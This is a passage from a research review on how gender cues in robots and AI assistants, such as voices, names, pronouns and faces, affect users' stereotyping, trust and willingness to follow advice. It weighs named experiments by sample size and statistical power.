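People made an average of 3 errors with the sewing box and 1.8 with the tool box. They were also less willing to accept the robot's help in future after the sewing task, rating their willingness at 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.1 after the tool task. Kuchenbrandt suggested to Motherboard that people may see robots as slightly male and so find them more natural partners for male work.

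A simpler explanation, which Kuchenbrandt also raised, is that participants were less familiar with sewing equipment. They would then have been less able to spot a bad instruction. The researchers acknowledge that some of the extra errors came from people following the robot's wrong advice. That would mean people deferred to the robot more on the sewing task, and afterwards wanted its help less.

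Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel (2017) had 120 people work with a male or female NAO robot on memory, listening and visual exercises related to either stereotypically male or stereotypically female academic subjects. Participants were more willing to have further contact with the robot when its gender did not match the gender stereotype of the subject.

This seems to contradict Tay and colleagues, but their participants judged whether a robot belonged in a job. Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel's participants were learners, and might have found an unexpected teacher more interesting. If so, a company that matched its assistant's gender to the subject could make the assistant look more suitable in an app store but slightly less appealing to use again. This is speculative, because wanting to meet a robot again in an experiment isn't the same as using an assistant every day.

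### Changing a pronoun, or removing the cues

Most of these robots had a gendered voice, and many also had a gendered name or face. Rea and colleagues (2015) varied only one gender cue, calling a NAO robot either "he" or "she" while always naming it Taylor. They had 39 people chat with it about everyday topics such as hobbies, work and school.

The pronoun alone changed the gender that people perceived. This matters for text assistants, because a company can call an assistant "she" in its marketing or help pages without giving it a body or a voice. The team wanted to test whether gender would lead people to stereotype the robot, but Perugia and Lisy list no effect of the pronoun on how participants judged or treated it. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed all but a very large effect, so it is weak evidence that the perceived gender makes no difference.

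There was also no version of Taylor called "it". If people already tend to see a NAO as male, calling Taylor "he" may have changed nothing, and any difference between the versions may have come entirely from "she".

Jung and colleagues (2016) included a robot without gender cues. In a music-listening session, 144 undergraduates met a robot that wore a man's hat, pink earmuffs or neither, and rated it on a seven-point scale from male to female. They saw the robot with earmuffs as female and the robot with no accessory as male.

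Reviewers disagree about whether the hat, supposedly a male cue, made the robot seem more male. Perugia and Lisy report that students saw the robot as more male without it, whereas Widder (2022), in *Gender and Robots*, says that the hat made the robot seem even more male. Schiebinger cites the experiment as evidence that a hat or earmuffs are enough to give a robot a gender. But in both of the other accounts, the robot seemed male even without the hat, which is the most important point for designers.

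Jung and colleagues concluded that people see robots as male by default. Widder objects that they tested only one robot, so the result may apply only to that model. Because the robot talked with the students, Perugia and Lisy suspect that it also had a gendered voice. If the robot without an accessory sounded male, people were responding to a strong gender cue, not to an absence of cues.

The students also gave the robot with earmuffs higher ratings for anxiety and for animacy, the sense that it is alive. Earmuffs are unusual on a robot, so these ratings may reflect the accessory more than gender.

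Paetzel and colleagues (2016) made female, male and neutral versions of Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The 48 participants' perceptions of gender did not differ significantly between the neutral and male faces. This again suggests a masculine default, although an experiment this small could have missed a modest difference. About 85% of the participants were also men.

Their other results show that the remaining cues can matter a lot. When Furhat used its face and voice, people saw the female version as more intelligent, responsible and pleasant than the male one. But when it used only facial expressions, they saw the male version as more familiar and trustworthy. Nobody predicted this reversal from a gender stereotype, and some of the differences may be due to chance because so few people rated the robot on so many adjectives.

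You and Lin's grey robot is weaker evidence. It had a neutral colour, a neutral voice and medium-length hair, but the study had no manipulation check, so we can't know whether people saw it as genderless or as another male robot.

### Does meeting the robot weaken the stereotype?

Perugia and Lisy observe that most of the experiments in which a robot's gender had an overall effect used pictures. The better-information view predicts this, and two of the live experiments fit it. In Ghazali's game, a friendly expression affected trust and requests for help, and in Kuchenbrandt's experiment, the type of task affected people's willingness to accept help. The robot's gender affected none of these outcomes.

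But live experiments could also find fewer effects because their manipulations failed or their samples were too small.

| Experiment | People | Intended gender perceived? | Effect of the robot's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay and colleagues | 164 | Yes | More acceptance when gender fitted the job, no effect on trust |
| Jung and colleagues | 144 | Partly | Higher animacy and anxiety ratings for the female robot |
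| Siegel and colleagues | 134 | Not checked | More donations to the female robot, mainly from men |
| Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel | 120 | Yes | More interest in further contact when gender and subject did not match |
| Kuchenbrandt and colleagues | 73 | Yes | Men worked faster with the male robot |
| Ghazali and colleagues | 72 | Yes | None on trust or requests for help |
| You and Lin | 64 | Not checked | Men found the female robot more credible |
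| Paetzel and colleagues | 48 | Partly | Varied with whether the robot spoke |
| Rea and colleagues | 39 | Yes | None listed |
| Makenova and colleagues | 36 | Not checked | More money for the female robot |
| Powers and colleagues | 33 | Yes | More explanation to the male robot |

Failed manipulations don't explain the null results very well. Participants perceived the intended gender in the experiments that found little or no effect, those by Ghazali, Kuchenbrandt and Rea. In Kuchenbrandt's pre-test, only 61% of listeners thought the female voice was a woman's, but in the experiment itself people rated Nera as fairly female and Nero as clearly male, perhaps because the names helped.

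Sample size is a more convincing explanation. All four experiments in the table with more than 100 people found some effect of gender. But in an experiment outside the table, Thellman and colleagues (2018) had a NAO explain to 118 people why they shouldn't fear robots, and Perugia and Lisy list no effect for it. The small experiments with positive results are hard to rely on, because with 33 or 36 people only a large observed difference reaches significance.

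Larger samples might therefore show that gender often matters in live encounters, but not necessarily that people stereotype the robots they meet. Only Tay and colleagues found a clear preference for the robot that matched the stereotype. Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel found the reverse, and the museum visitors mostly favoured robots of the opposite sex.

Researchers have also tended to ask different questions about pictured robots and live ones. People who see a picture usually rate the robot's traits and its suitability for jobs, where stereotypes show up most readily. People who meet a robot more often report how much they trust or like it, or do something such as donate. When Tay and colleagues asked about acceptance in a job, which is close to suitability, they found the stereotype in a live encounter too. The different questions may therefore partly explain why results differ between pictures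 and live robots. To test this, researchers would need to show the same gendered robot to some people in a picture and to others in person, and ask both groups the same questions. Perugia and Lisy list this comparison as a gap in the research.

They also call for experiments that follow people over time, whereas Kuchenbrandt's participants spent only about ten minutes with their robot. One result they cite gives reason to doubt that stereotypes would fade with longer use. In an experiment with repeated meetings, Paetzel and colleagues found that people formed an impression of a robot's warmth and competence within two minutes and did not revise it later. That experiment wasn't about gender, and people may have had little reason to change their minds. But if first impressions of an assistant become fixed as quickly, any effect of its name or voice in the first two minutes could last much longer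 than the better-information view predicts.

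## What the robot studies show together, and what they predict for assistants

When reading these experiments one at a time, it is easy to remember the striking results and forget the dull ones. Perugia and Lisy guard against this in their review by using fixed rules for including studies. Theirs is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied and how, but does not estimate effect sizes.

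The reviewers searched five databases in May 2021 and found 553 records, or 470 after removing duplicates, covers and tables of contents. They kept 217 after reading the abstracts, 48 after skimming the papers, and 35 after reading those in full. A study qualified only if it gave the same humanoid robot at least two genders. This rule excluded experiments in which the "female" and "male" robots were different models, because participants might have been reacting to some other difference between the machines.

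Together, the 35 papers had 3,902 participants and 132 outcome measures. The participants were young adults, probably students, in 60% of the papers and children in another 20%.

### What they counted

The robot's gender had a main effect on 22 of the 132 measures (17%) and an interaction effect on 32 (24%). It had no main effect on any of the 10 measures of competence, 15 of likability or 8 of acceptance. Perugia and Lisy conclude that a robot's gender mostly affects stereotyping, such as ratings of communal traits or suitability for a task.

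We can use their summaries of the papers to check how far the main effects are concentrated in picture studies. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. So even if gender had no effect, we would expect about 6.6 of 132 tests to be significant (132 × 0.05).

| Papers | Measures | Main effects found | Expected by chance |
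|---|---|---|---|
| The three picture papers | 13 | 10 | 0.7 |
| The other 32 papers | 119 | 12 | 6.0 |
| All 35 papers | 132 | 22 | 6.6 |

Chance can't explain the results from pictures. Outside those three papers, the robot's gender affected about one measure in ten, and as many as half of those effects could be false positives. If the tests were independent, chance would produce 12 or more significant results about one time in fifty, so some of the effects are probably real. But the tests aren't independent, because many used the same participants, and two of the papers report on the same 58 people. Researchers may also have left null results unpublished.

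The 12 effects outside the picture papers don't look much like stereotyping either. They include differences in donations, smiles, the number of words people spoke and how pretty a robot seemed. The one closest to a stereotyped trait is emotional intelligence, which participants rated higher in the male robot, against the researchers' expectations.

The conclusion about stereotyping therefore depends heavily on three papers, all co-written by Friederike Eyssel. Later work by other teams gives it some independent support. Grassini and colleagues found that people preferred a masculine robot for masculine tasks. Perugia and Lisy mention a 2021 study in which the gender of a robot's face and voice affected how agentic it seemed, but not how communal.

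Trust is hard to classify as either a stereotyping outcome or one of the others. In the review's summaries, six of the 22 main effects concern trust, and in five of those, people trusted the female robot more. The exception comes from Law and colleagues (2020), whose 198 participants read or heard about a robot in an office and trusted the male version more. In their second experiment, with 421 people, the robot's gender made no difference to trust.

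The interaction effects are harder to compare with chance, because researchers can test several on each measure. An experiment that varies the task and includes male and female users allows three tests: robot gender with the task, with the user's gender, and with both together. With three tests per measure, chance would produce at least one false positive on about 19 of the 132 measures (14%), compared with 6.6 measures if there were only one test for each. The actual count of 32 is higher than both, but some experiments had more factors and so allowed more tests, which means the excess over chance could be modest.

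### What the missing effects rule out

A null result is informative only if the study had enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two groups of *n* people each, the smallest difference they can detect with that power is about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. For 30 people per group, this is 0.72, or 0.74 by a more exact calculation.

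In Grassini's experiment, people preferred a masculine robot for masculine tasks by about 0.4 standard deviations. A study with 30 people per group would detect an effect of that size only about one time in three, and it would need about 100 per group to detect it 80% of the time. For comparison, *The sound of persuasion*, an experiment that used AI voices to phone people about politics, had 4,300 participants.

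Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 30 people per group, the observed difference must be at least 0.52 standard deviations to be significant, so if the true difference is 0.4, every significant result will overstate it.

Still, many weak tests can add up to fairly good evidence. Suppose people liked female robots more than male ones by 0.4 standard deviations, and each of the 15 likability measures came from a separate study with 30 people per group. The chance that all 15 would miss the effect is about 0.2%. If the true difference were 0.2 standard deviations, all 15 would miss it about 15% of the time. So the review is decent evidence against a moderate effect on likability, but not against a small one. The same reasoning applies to competence and acceptance, though less strongly because there are fewer measures.

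Small samples alone don't explain why experiments with live robots found so much less than those with pictures. The picture papers had only 60, 83 and 107 participants, yet they found effects on 10 of their 13 measures. If the true effects had been around 0.4 standard deviations, most of these tests should have missed them. Either the effects in pictures are larger than that, or the researchers were lucky or selective.

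### Counting results instead of pooling them

Counting significant results, which statisticians call "vote counting", ignores most of the information in a study. If two experiments with 30 people per group each found that participants trusted Paul more than Emma by 0.4 standard deviations, each would have a p-value of about 0.13, and a vote counter would record two null results. A meta-analysis would average the two differences, giving more weight to more precise studies, and the combined p-value would be about 0.03. If most studies have low power, adding more of them can make a vote counter more confident in the wrong conclusion.

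A vote count also doesn't show the direction of each effect. Some of the 22 main effects contradict gender stereotypes, and in places the review's text and summary table give different directions for the same effect. According to the text, people said more words to the female robot in the first-date experiment, but the table and the original researchers' report both show that they said more to the male one.

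Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis on the gender of robots or AI assistants, although several researchers have pooled studies on related questions. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) combines 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of how customers respond to machines and to human staff. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) is a meta-analysis of humanlike cues in text chatbots.

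The closest evidence is *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey*, which covers 82 samples from 42 articles. It reports that making a chatbot more humanlike generally improves customers' responses, and that the size of the benefit depends partly on the chatbot's gender. This suggests that gender matters for chatbots as well as robots. But the meta-analysis compares more humanlike chatbots with less humanlike ones, so it doesn't show whether customers trust a chatbot named Emma more than one named Paul.

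Part of the problem is that researchers measure perceived gender in different ways. Seaborn and colleagues found more than 50 different measures of it in 51 papers. Three of these papers used the same inventory of masculine and feminine traits, but each chose different items from it. When two experiments disagree, it is therefore hard to tell whether they created the same difference in perceived gender.

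### Whether anyone perceived the gender

Some researchers set a machine's gender without measuring how people perceived it. Seaborn and colleagues assessed 191 papers from 2014 to 2024 and excluded 54 for this reason. That is 28% of the papers assessed, which they round up to one-third in the abstract. But 60 of the 191 turned out not to be about a machine's gender, and 43 of the papers they kept had manipulated it. A fairer figure is therefore 54 of the 97 papers that manipulated gender, or more than half.

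Perugia and Lisy found a similar problem in their smaller set of 35 papers. Only 19 tested statistically whether participants perceived the intended gender. Another three asked participants but ran no statistical test, and 13 did not check.

Failing to check whether participants perceived a robot's gender weakens a positive result less than a null one. If people donate more to one robot than to another that differs only in its gender cues, something about those cues changed their behaviour, even if it's unclear whether they perceived a gender.

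A manipulation that only partly works can hide an effect. Suppose that 75% of participants perceive the intended gender and 25% perceive the opposite one. A true difference of 0.4 standard deviations would then be measured as 0.2, because the responses of the mistaken participants cancel out some of the others. The researchers would need about 400 people per group, instead of 100, to detect it.

Passing a manipulation check isn't always enough either. In Ghazali's game, which tested whether players would let a robot adviser decide for them, gender ratings of the female and male faces differed significantly. But Perugia and Lisy point out that the averages were 6.1 for the female face and 5.5 for the male one, apparently on a single seven-point scale. If they have read the scale correctly, players saw both advisers as the same gender. The similar number of requests for help would then be weak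 evidence of how people defer to women's and men's faces.

Most researchers also made it hard to find out whether people saw a machine as neutral. Of the 51 studies that Seaborn and colleagues analysed, 84% included "female" among the genders and 82% included "male", but only eight (16%) included "neutral". Two included "ambiguous" and two "agender".

Many of the rating scales ran from "masculine" to "feminine". A score in the middle is as hard to interpret as a "neutral" option, and it could also mean that the robot seems equally masculine and feminine. Separate scales for masculinity and femininity avoid part of this problem, since a robot can score low on both. With a single scale, a company testing an assistant meant to be neutral could get an average score near the middle without knowing whether users see a genderless machine or half of them see a woman and half see a man.

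### Five predictions for assistants

1. Gender cues will change the traits and tasks that people associate with an assistant more than they change overall trust or liking.

This is fairly well supported for first impressions. People judged pictured robots by gender when they rated traits or suitability for jobs, and Tay and colleagues found a similar preference when people met a robot in person, but no effect on trust. A moderate difference in how much people like Emma and Paul is unlikely, given the lack of effects on likability.

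The main counter-evidence comes from customer service. Perugia and Lisy added a short survey of five papers from 2021 and 2022, three of them about service robots. In one, customers were more satisfied with a female robot than a male one. In another, people felt more comfortable and in control when the robot's gender matched their own. Liu, Sun and colleagues also found a general preference for female robots in over 1,100 survey responses on 23 robots (*Exploring the Impacts of Human-Robot Gender Match on Users’ Perceptions of Robots*), though those robots may have differed in more than gender. Since assistants do service work, a small overall preference for Emma would not be surprising.

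2. Effects of gender will shrink when people actually use the assistant.

The evidence for this is suggestive. At least four live experiments in Perugia and Lisy's review measured stereotyped traits such as warmth, dominance or assertiveness, and none found a main effect of the robot's gender. Three had fewer than 40 participants, but Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel's had 120, enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation.

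Zhou and colleagues, who compared responses to machines and to people, also provide indirect support. When participants only imagined an interaction, they rated machines about 0.7 standard deviations lower on qualities such as rapport and empathy. In real-time interactions, this gap disappeared. But the gap in perceived competence was larger face to face (0.7 standard deviations) than through a computer (0.3), so contact doesn't weaken every prejudice about machines. Tay's participants still preferred the stereotypical robot after meeting it, so preferences about jobs may last longer than beliefs about traits.

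3. Leaving out gender cues will not ensure that people see an assistant as neutral, and those who assign it a gender will more often choose male.

There is strong evidence that withholding gender from a humanoid robot does not reliably stop people from assigning it one. People have treated supposedly neutral robots as male when watching videos of them, meeting them in person and naming them. In an early experiment by Powers and a colleague, 73% of participants misjudged the gender of a robot whose female voice the researchers had dampened. Widder also concluded from 46 studies that people see robots as male by default, though the two reviews draw on many of the same experiments.

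The prediction that users will choose "male" is less certain for a text assistant like Beacon, because it lacks the humanoid body that may make a robot look masculine. Researchers seldom offered a neutral option, so a much better test would let users say "no gender" without prompting them to choose a gender.

4. The task and the user's gender will decide whether a female or male assistant has the advantage.

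Robot studies support the idea that people sometimes favour a robot of their own gender and sometimes one of the opposite gender, but they are poor at predicting which. Perugia and Lisy counted 16 interactions between robot gender and participants' gender, split evenly between the two patterns. Half of the same-gender results come from children, and about half of the opposite-gender results come from a single experiment, the donation appeal at the museum in Boston. Liu and colleagues found neither pattern.

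When people judge a robot's suitability for a job, they tend to prefer one whose gender matches the job's stereotype, but Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel's learners preferred a mismatch. In another experiment, 45 women learned web programming with a robot, and those who had a female robot and stereotypically male material, also a mismatch, learned most. Researchers will need larger samples to settle this, because detecting a difference between how men and women respond takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

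5. Effects on deference will be inconsistent from study to study.

The robot experiments so far fit this description. A female robot raised more money than a male one in two of three donation studies. Gender made no difference in the experiments on following instructions and requesting help. *The advisor robot* found that participants said they were more willing to take health advice from a robot with a male voice. According to Perugia and Lisy's summary, 91% said they would follow the advice of an adult-looking robot with a male voice, but only 50% said so when its voice was female. With a childlike face, the figures were 100% for the male voice and 91% for the female voice. Each percentage probably represents only about a dozen people, because the 98 participants were divided among so many voices and head shapes.

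Almost any set of results would fit the prediction that a persona's gender affects deference inconsistently, so we need to say what would disprove it. Donations may reflect generosity or attraction, while following advice depends on who seems knowledgeable. If so, large studies of the same kind of advice should agree with each other, provided users demonstrably perceive the persona's gender. Such agreement would mean that the inconsistency so far came from mixing different kinds of deference and running small experiments. Users might then predictably favour a male persona's advice on, for example, a leaking boiler.

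## Experiments with female and male assistant voices

An assistant that speaks but has no body gives users one strong gender cue, which they hear whenever it talks, and no appearance to confirm or contradict it. The effect of gender can depend on the medium. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) found that gender affected people's judgements of AI managers shown as faces, but not of managers described only in text. They didn't test voices, which give users more information than a pronoun but less than a face.

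An ordinary female or male voice makes an assistant's intended gender clear. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), people used an assistant that made mistakes and rated its gender on a five-point scale. The assistant's voice explained about 90% of the variation in the ratings, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. Many robot experiments are hard to interpret because participants didn't perceive the intended gender, but this is less of a worry with such voices. Users are also unlikely to assume by default that the assistant is male, because they don't have to guess its gender.

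Two voices never differ only in gender. In the same experiment, the feminine voice also sounded more humanlike than the masculine one. *Do Men Have No Need for “Feminist” Artificial Intelligence?* (Moradbakhti, Schreibelmayr and Mara, 2022) describes an earlier study in which men and women both preferred a male synthetic voice and found it more persuasive. But those listeners also heard the female voice as squeakier, softer and faster. If an experiment uses only one voice for each gender, it's hard to tell whether people are reacting to women's voices in general or to poor speech synthesis.

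### The talking tutor of 1997

In an experiment that later researchers often return to, Nass and colleagues had a computer with a female or male voice teach 40 people about computers and technology and about love and relationships. A second computer, also with a female or male voice, then praised the first one's teaching. Each computer's words were the same in either voice, and the researchers did not mislead anyone about where the voices came from.

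The experiment tested three stereotypes. The first was that people take praise more seriously when it comes from a man. Participants rated the tutor as more competent and friendlier when a male voice had praised it. The second was that people dislike dominance in women, and judging someone's teaching is fairly dominant behaviour. Participants found the judging computer less friendly when its voice was female. The third was that men know about technology and women about relationships, and participants' ratings of the tutors' expertise matched this stereotype.

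The result for expertise was very large. *User Perceptions and Stereotypic Responses to Gender and Age of Voice Assistants* (Watkins, 2021) reports F(1, 16) = 11.14, which means that the match between voice and topic explained about 41% of the variation not due to other factors. Judging by the 16 in the brackets, only about 20 of the 40 participants were included in this test, so the true effect was probably smaller.

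Afterwards, according to Watkins, every participant said that the female and male computers were no different and denied holding stereotypes. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, Nass's later book for general readers, adds that men and women stereotyped the computers alike. Both details fit the social-actor account. However, all three findings are about ratings, and nobody had to decide whether to act on what a computer told them.

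Nass told Stanford News in 1995 that some women had complained about this line of research, which had found that people considered female voices more nurturing but less effective as evaluators.

### The same lesson with modern voices

Jones and Zellou, in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024), adapted the tutoring part of the 1997 experiment for 85 American students. A "TutorBot" with Amazon's synthetic voices gave each student ten facts on each of the same two topics, using a female voice for one topic and a male voice for the other. The students then took a memory test and rated the tutor's competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likability.

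The voice's gender made no significant difference to any of these, on either topic. The students did pay attention to the voices, because they rated tutors with a Spanish accent as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful than tutors with an American accent.

The stereotype may still have a moderate effect, though one as large as in 1997 now looks very unlikely. According to the statistical model, students rated a voice about 0.3 standard deviations more competent when it suited the topic's stereotype than when it didn't. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11), but the margin of error runs from just below zero to about 0.65. The design was also weak for testing this effect, because each student heard only one pairing of voice and topic, so the researchers had to compare different students with each other. The facts also appeared on the screen, which gave students less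 reason to attend to the voice.

Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, nevertheless write that vocal cues alone are enough to make people stereotype a computer's competence and expertise. The issue was practical for them because someone had asked them to offer a female alternative to the male voice of an AI that helps run live events. They cite two 2025 works by Duan and colleagues: a scoping review of gender stereotypes in AI, and a work about generative AI with no assigned gender and the effect of its wording. Neither is an obvious source for a claim about voices. The claim fits the 1997 experiment much better than it fits Jones and Zellou's.

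### Female voices that sound more competent

Other recent experiments did find that a voice's gender changed trait ratings, but not always in the direction of the stereotype. Jones and Zellou describe one by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg (2020) that matched the stereotype. People who used a female-voiced assistant rated it more likable and less competent than others rated a male-voiced one. In *Trust in gendered voice assistants*, by contrast, listeners thought the female voice more competent and the male voice particularly secure.

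In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant’s Gender*, 395 people judged an assistant that makes follow-up calls after childbirth. The assistant had a female or male voice and either kept to normal conversation, volunteered facts, or shared feelings and opinions. Participants also favoured the female voice here, rating it both warmer and more competent. Sharing feelings and opinions made the assistant seem warmer too.

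Social role theory can explain the competence rating, because people associate the care of mothers and babies with women and may expect women to be better at it. But a general preference for female voices would produce the same result. The researchers tested only one task, and we can't tell these explanations apart without also testing a stereotypically male one.

The experimenters also asked how willing people would be to disclose personal information on the call. Disclosing is a mild form of deference, since a hospital calls to get answers. In their statistical model, people who found the assistant warm and competent saw more benefit and less risk in disclosing, which predicted greater willingness to do it. Perceived benefits mattered more than perceived risks. As with the robot that gave health advice, these links are only correlations, because the experimenters controlled the voice but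 not the impression it made. It is also easier to say you would disclose personal information to a machine than to do it.

The robot studies suggested that gender cues would affect trait ratings more than trust. Voice gender does seem to affect trait ratings, but a male voice chosen to make an assistant sound competent could easily make it sound less competent.

### Trust depends more on the task

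In *Gender and task effects of human–machine communication* (Lee, Park and Kim, 2024), 172 people used the Korean version of Siri on their own iPhones, with a female or male voice, for either functional or social tasks. They trusted Siri more with functional tasks. The voice's gender made no significant difference overall, but with about 86 people per voice, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.43 standard deviations or more.

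*Gender and accent stereotypes in communication with an intelligent virtual assistant* (Piercy, Montgomery-Vestecka and Lee, 2025) similarly found, in a study of 270 students, that Siri's gender and accent (American or Indian) had little effect on their own. Students who gave Siri functional tasks rated it as more reliable and understandable and had more faith in it. Neuteboom and de Graaf's experiment with pictures of Pepper showed the same pattern.

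A female voice sometimes has an advantage, mainly in health advice. Chris Mayhorn, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, told National Geographic about a study in which people trusted a female voice more for medication advice and considered female voices more benevolent.

Watkins found something similar, but only when participants were told that the assistant was often wrong. The 112 participants, aged either 18 to 23 or 65 to 85, read health questions aloud to a simulated smart speaker and played its recorded answers. Before each answer, a screen told them that the assistant had been right 95% or 45% of the time. The voice was either young or old and either female or male. Overall trust did not differ between the voices, but when the stated reliability was 45%, participants trusted the young female voice more than the other three. Watkins had predicted that they would trust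 it least.

Familiarity might explain this, because commercial assistants usually sound like young women. Perceived age might also matter. Listeners in a pilot test judged the "young" female voice to be 26 on average and the "young" male voice to be 18, which may have seemed too young for someone giving advice on blood sugar. The two older voices spoke at about half the normal speed, which may have annoyed listeners.

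The result fits poorly with the view that people stereotype only when they lack better information, because participants had a relevant figure and the voice still mattered when that figure was bad. Perhaps people look for other reasons to trust an assistant once they learn that it is often wrong. But the experiment tested many combinations and each person heard each one only once, so the finding would need to be replicated before designers relied on it.

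### Men and women as listeners

In a follow-up analysis of their experiment, Lee and colleagues found that men trusted the male-voiced Siri more than the female-voiced one on two dimensions of trust, while women showed no preference. Piercy and colleagues also found that results depended on whether Siri's gender matched the student's, and that this effect varied with the accent.

Men's reactions also account for the main result of the finance-coach experiment by Moradbakhti and colleagues. They showed 282 people a video of an AI assistant for personal banking with a female or male synthetic voice. The assistant had either high agency, acting largely on its own, or low agency, leaving more to the user. The researchers asked whether the assistant satisfied users' psychological needs to feel in control, capable and connected to others, and whether people intended to use it. These questions did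 not measure trust or ask for trait ratings, and only the one about intention comes close to measuring deference.

Neither the coach's voice nor its agency affected how capable or connected people felt. But men felt more in control with the low-agency female coach than with the high-agency one, and this went with a stronger intention to use it. Women showed no such difference. The researchers call the high-agency female coach "feminist", which explains the paper's title.

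A general dislike of pushy software doesn't explain this, because women should have shown it too. The result fits the stereotype that dominance is unbecoming in a woman, which Nass and colleagues tested with their judging computer in 1997, although men and women reportedly reacted alike in that study. This finding also rests on only the 154 men. If they were spread evenly, about 38 saw each version, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.64 standard deviations or more.

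Research on robots suggested that the user's gender would probably matter, but not in a predictable direction, and the direction also varies in the voice experiments. Men trusted a male Siri more, preferred a female finance coach when it left them in charge, and gave more money to a female robot in the Boston museum. Moradbakhti and colleagues also cite a study of chatbots that pressed people to pay overdue debts, in which female chatbots persuaded men more easily and women had no preference. In all of these studies, men reacted to the machine's gender more than women did. This pattern is more consistent than any preference for a machine of one's own or the opposite gender, though researchers may be more likely to report an effect in men when they find one.

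Goodman (2024), in *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, asked people to use voice assistants for guidance on medical symptoms. Feeling similar to the assistant predicted how much they trusted it, but sharing its gender and age did not. People may feel similar to an assistant because they already trust it.

### Doing what the voice suggests

Few experiments measure whether people follow a voice's advice or adopt its view. By far the largest is *The sound of persuasion*, in which AI agents phoned 4,300 people and tried to change their minds on a political topic. The agents all used the same prompt and were randomly assigned a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Male and female speakers usually differ in how they argue as well as how they sound, and this design separates the effect of the voice from that of the arguing style.

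Overall, female and male voices were equally persuasive. The experiment had enough participants to detect a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so this null result deserves more weight than all the null results on trust combined. But female voices, unlike male voices, were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes.

This is the clearest case in the voice research of a zero main effect concealing an interaction. With the boiler and the baby, each persona had an advantage on one task, but here only the female voice was at a disadvantage. A spoken Emma might be as convincing as Paul on most subjects but less so whenever the advice is not what users expect from a woman. Political views are a special case, though, because people have often held them for years and seldom find out whether they were right, whereas users with a leaking boiler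 learn sooner whether the advice worked.

Earlier work also suggested that the listener's gender matters. In a talk, Nass (2009) presented data on how much men and women conformed to female and male synthetic voices, and concluded that people identify with a voice on the basis of gender even when the speech is synthetic.

In *Talk, Drive, React* (Lunina and Choi, 2025), an AI instructor talked people through a simulated drive. They generally drove better when the instructor had a male voice, and they responded faster and remembered more when the male voice sounded human. People may obey a man more readily in a car, but they might equally have found that particular voice easier to follow. The researchers' analysis gives some support to the second explanation, because it links the benefit for learning to mental effort.

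From the robot studies, we would expect effects on deference to be inconsistent, but large studies of the same kind of advice to agree with each other. Only one large study of assistant voices has been done so far, and it tested one kind of persuasion, so we can't yet check whether large studies agree.

### Clips, calls and everyday use

| Experiment | People | Contact with the voice | Outcome | Effect of voice gender |
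|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues | 40 | Lesson and evaluation by talking computers | Trait ratings | Stereotyped on all three tests |
| Jones and Zellou | 85 | Recorded facts | Memory, trait ratings | None significant |
| Watkins | 112 | Recorded answers to set questions | Trust | None overall, young female voice ahead when reliability was low |
| Lee and colleagues | 172 | Siri on their own phones | Trust | None overall, men trusted the male voice more |
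| Piercy and colleagues | 270 | Siri | Trust | Little alone, varied with gender match and accent |
| Moradbakhti and colleagues | 282 | Video | Feeling of control, intention to use | Men preferred a female coach with low agency |
| *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant’s Gender* | 395 | Follow-up call scenario | Trait ratings, willingness to disclose | Female voice warmer and more competent |
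| *The sound of persuasion* | 4,300 | Live phone conversation | Change of political view | None overall, penalty for female voices on some positions |

In three of these eight experiments, people heard fixed recordings or watched a video. The assistant could respond to people only in the Siri experiments and the political phone calls. None of the eight is reported to have followed the same users through weeks of ordinary use.

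The prediction that effects of gender shrink with use therefore remains almost untested for voices. The live conversations showed no overall effect of gender, as the prediction implies, but neither did two of the three experiments with recordings or video. The live studies also measured trust and persuasion, while most of the positive results concern traits. A better test would randomly assign new users a female or male voice, leave it on their phones for a month, and check at the start and the end whether they act on what the assistant tells them. Companies that run speech assistants could do this more easily than universities because they already record what people ask and often what they do next.

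## Experiments with gender-ambiguous voices

Even if a company avoids gendered names and pronouns, any voice it gives an assistant will have a pitch. If Beacon speaks, its makers can come closest to withholding its gender by using a gender-ambiguous voice, which listeners can't reliably identify as female or male. The best-known example is Q, a non-commercial project whose makers presented it in 2019 as the first genderless voice.

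*Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (Koutsogiannaki, Mc Dowall and Agiomyrgiannakis, 2024) defines ambiguity in two ways. A voice is ambiguous if an individual listener is unsure of its gender, or if equal numbers of listeners hear a man and a woman. A voice can therefore meet the second definition even if every listener is sure of its gender.

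Researchers seldom make clear what kind of gender-ambiguous voice they mean. *Breaking the Binary* (De Cet, Obaid and Torre, 2025) reviewed 36 papers that used such voices, mostly in robots. In 32 of the papers, researchers labelled the voice with a term such as "gender-neutral" or "androgynous", but only five papers included a definition. Only about a third of the teams evaluated the voice itself. The others mostly used a supposedly neutral voice to keep gender out of an experiment about something else, without checking that it did.

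### Pitch, timbre and speaking style

The simplest way to make a gender-ambiguous voice is to shift the pitch of an ordinary one. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) gives the average speaking pitch as 100 to 120 hertz for men and 200 to 220 for women. Between about 145 and 165 hertz, pitch does not reliably indicate gender. Sound engineers measure pitch shifts in semitones, the step from one piano key to the next, and each semitone up multiplies the frequency by about 1.059.

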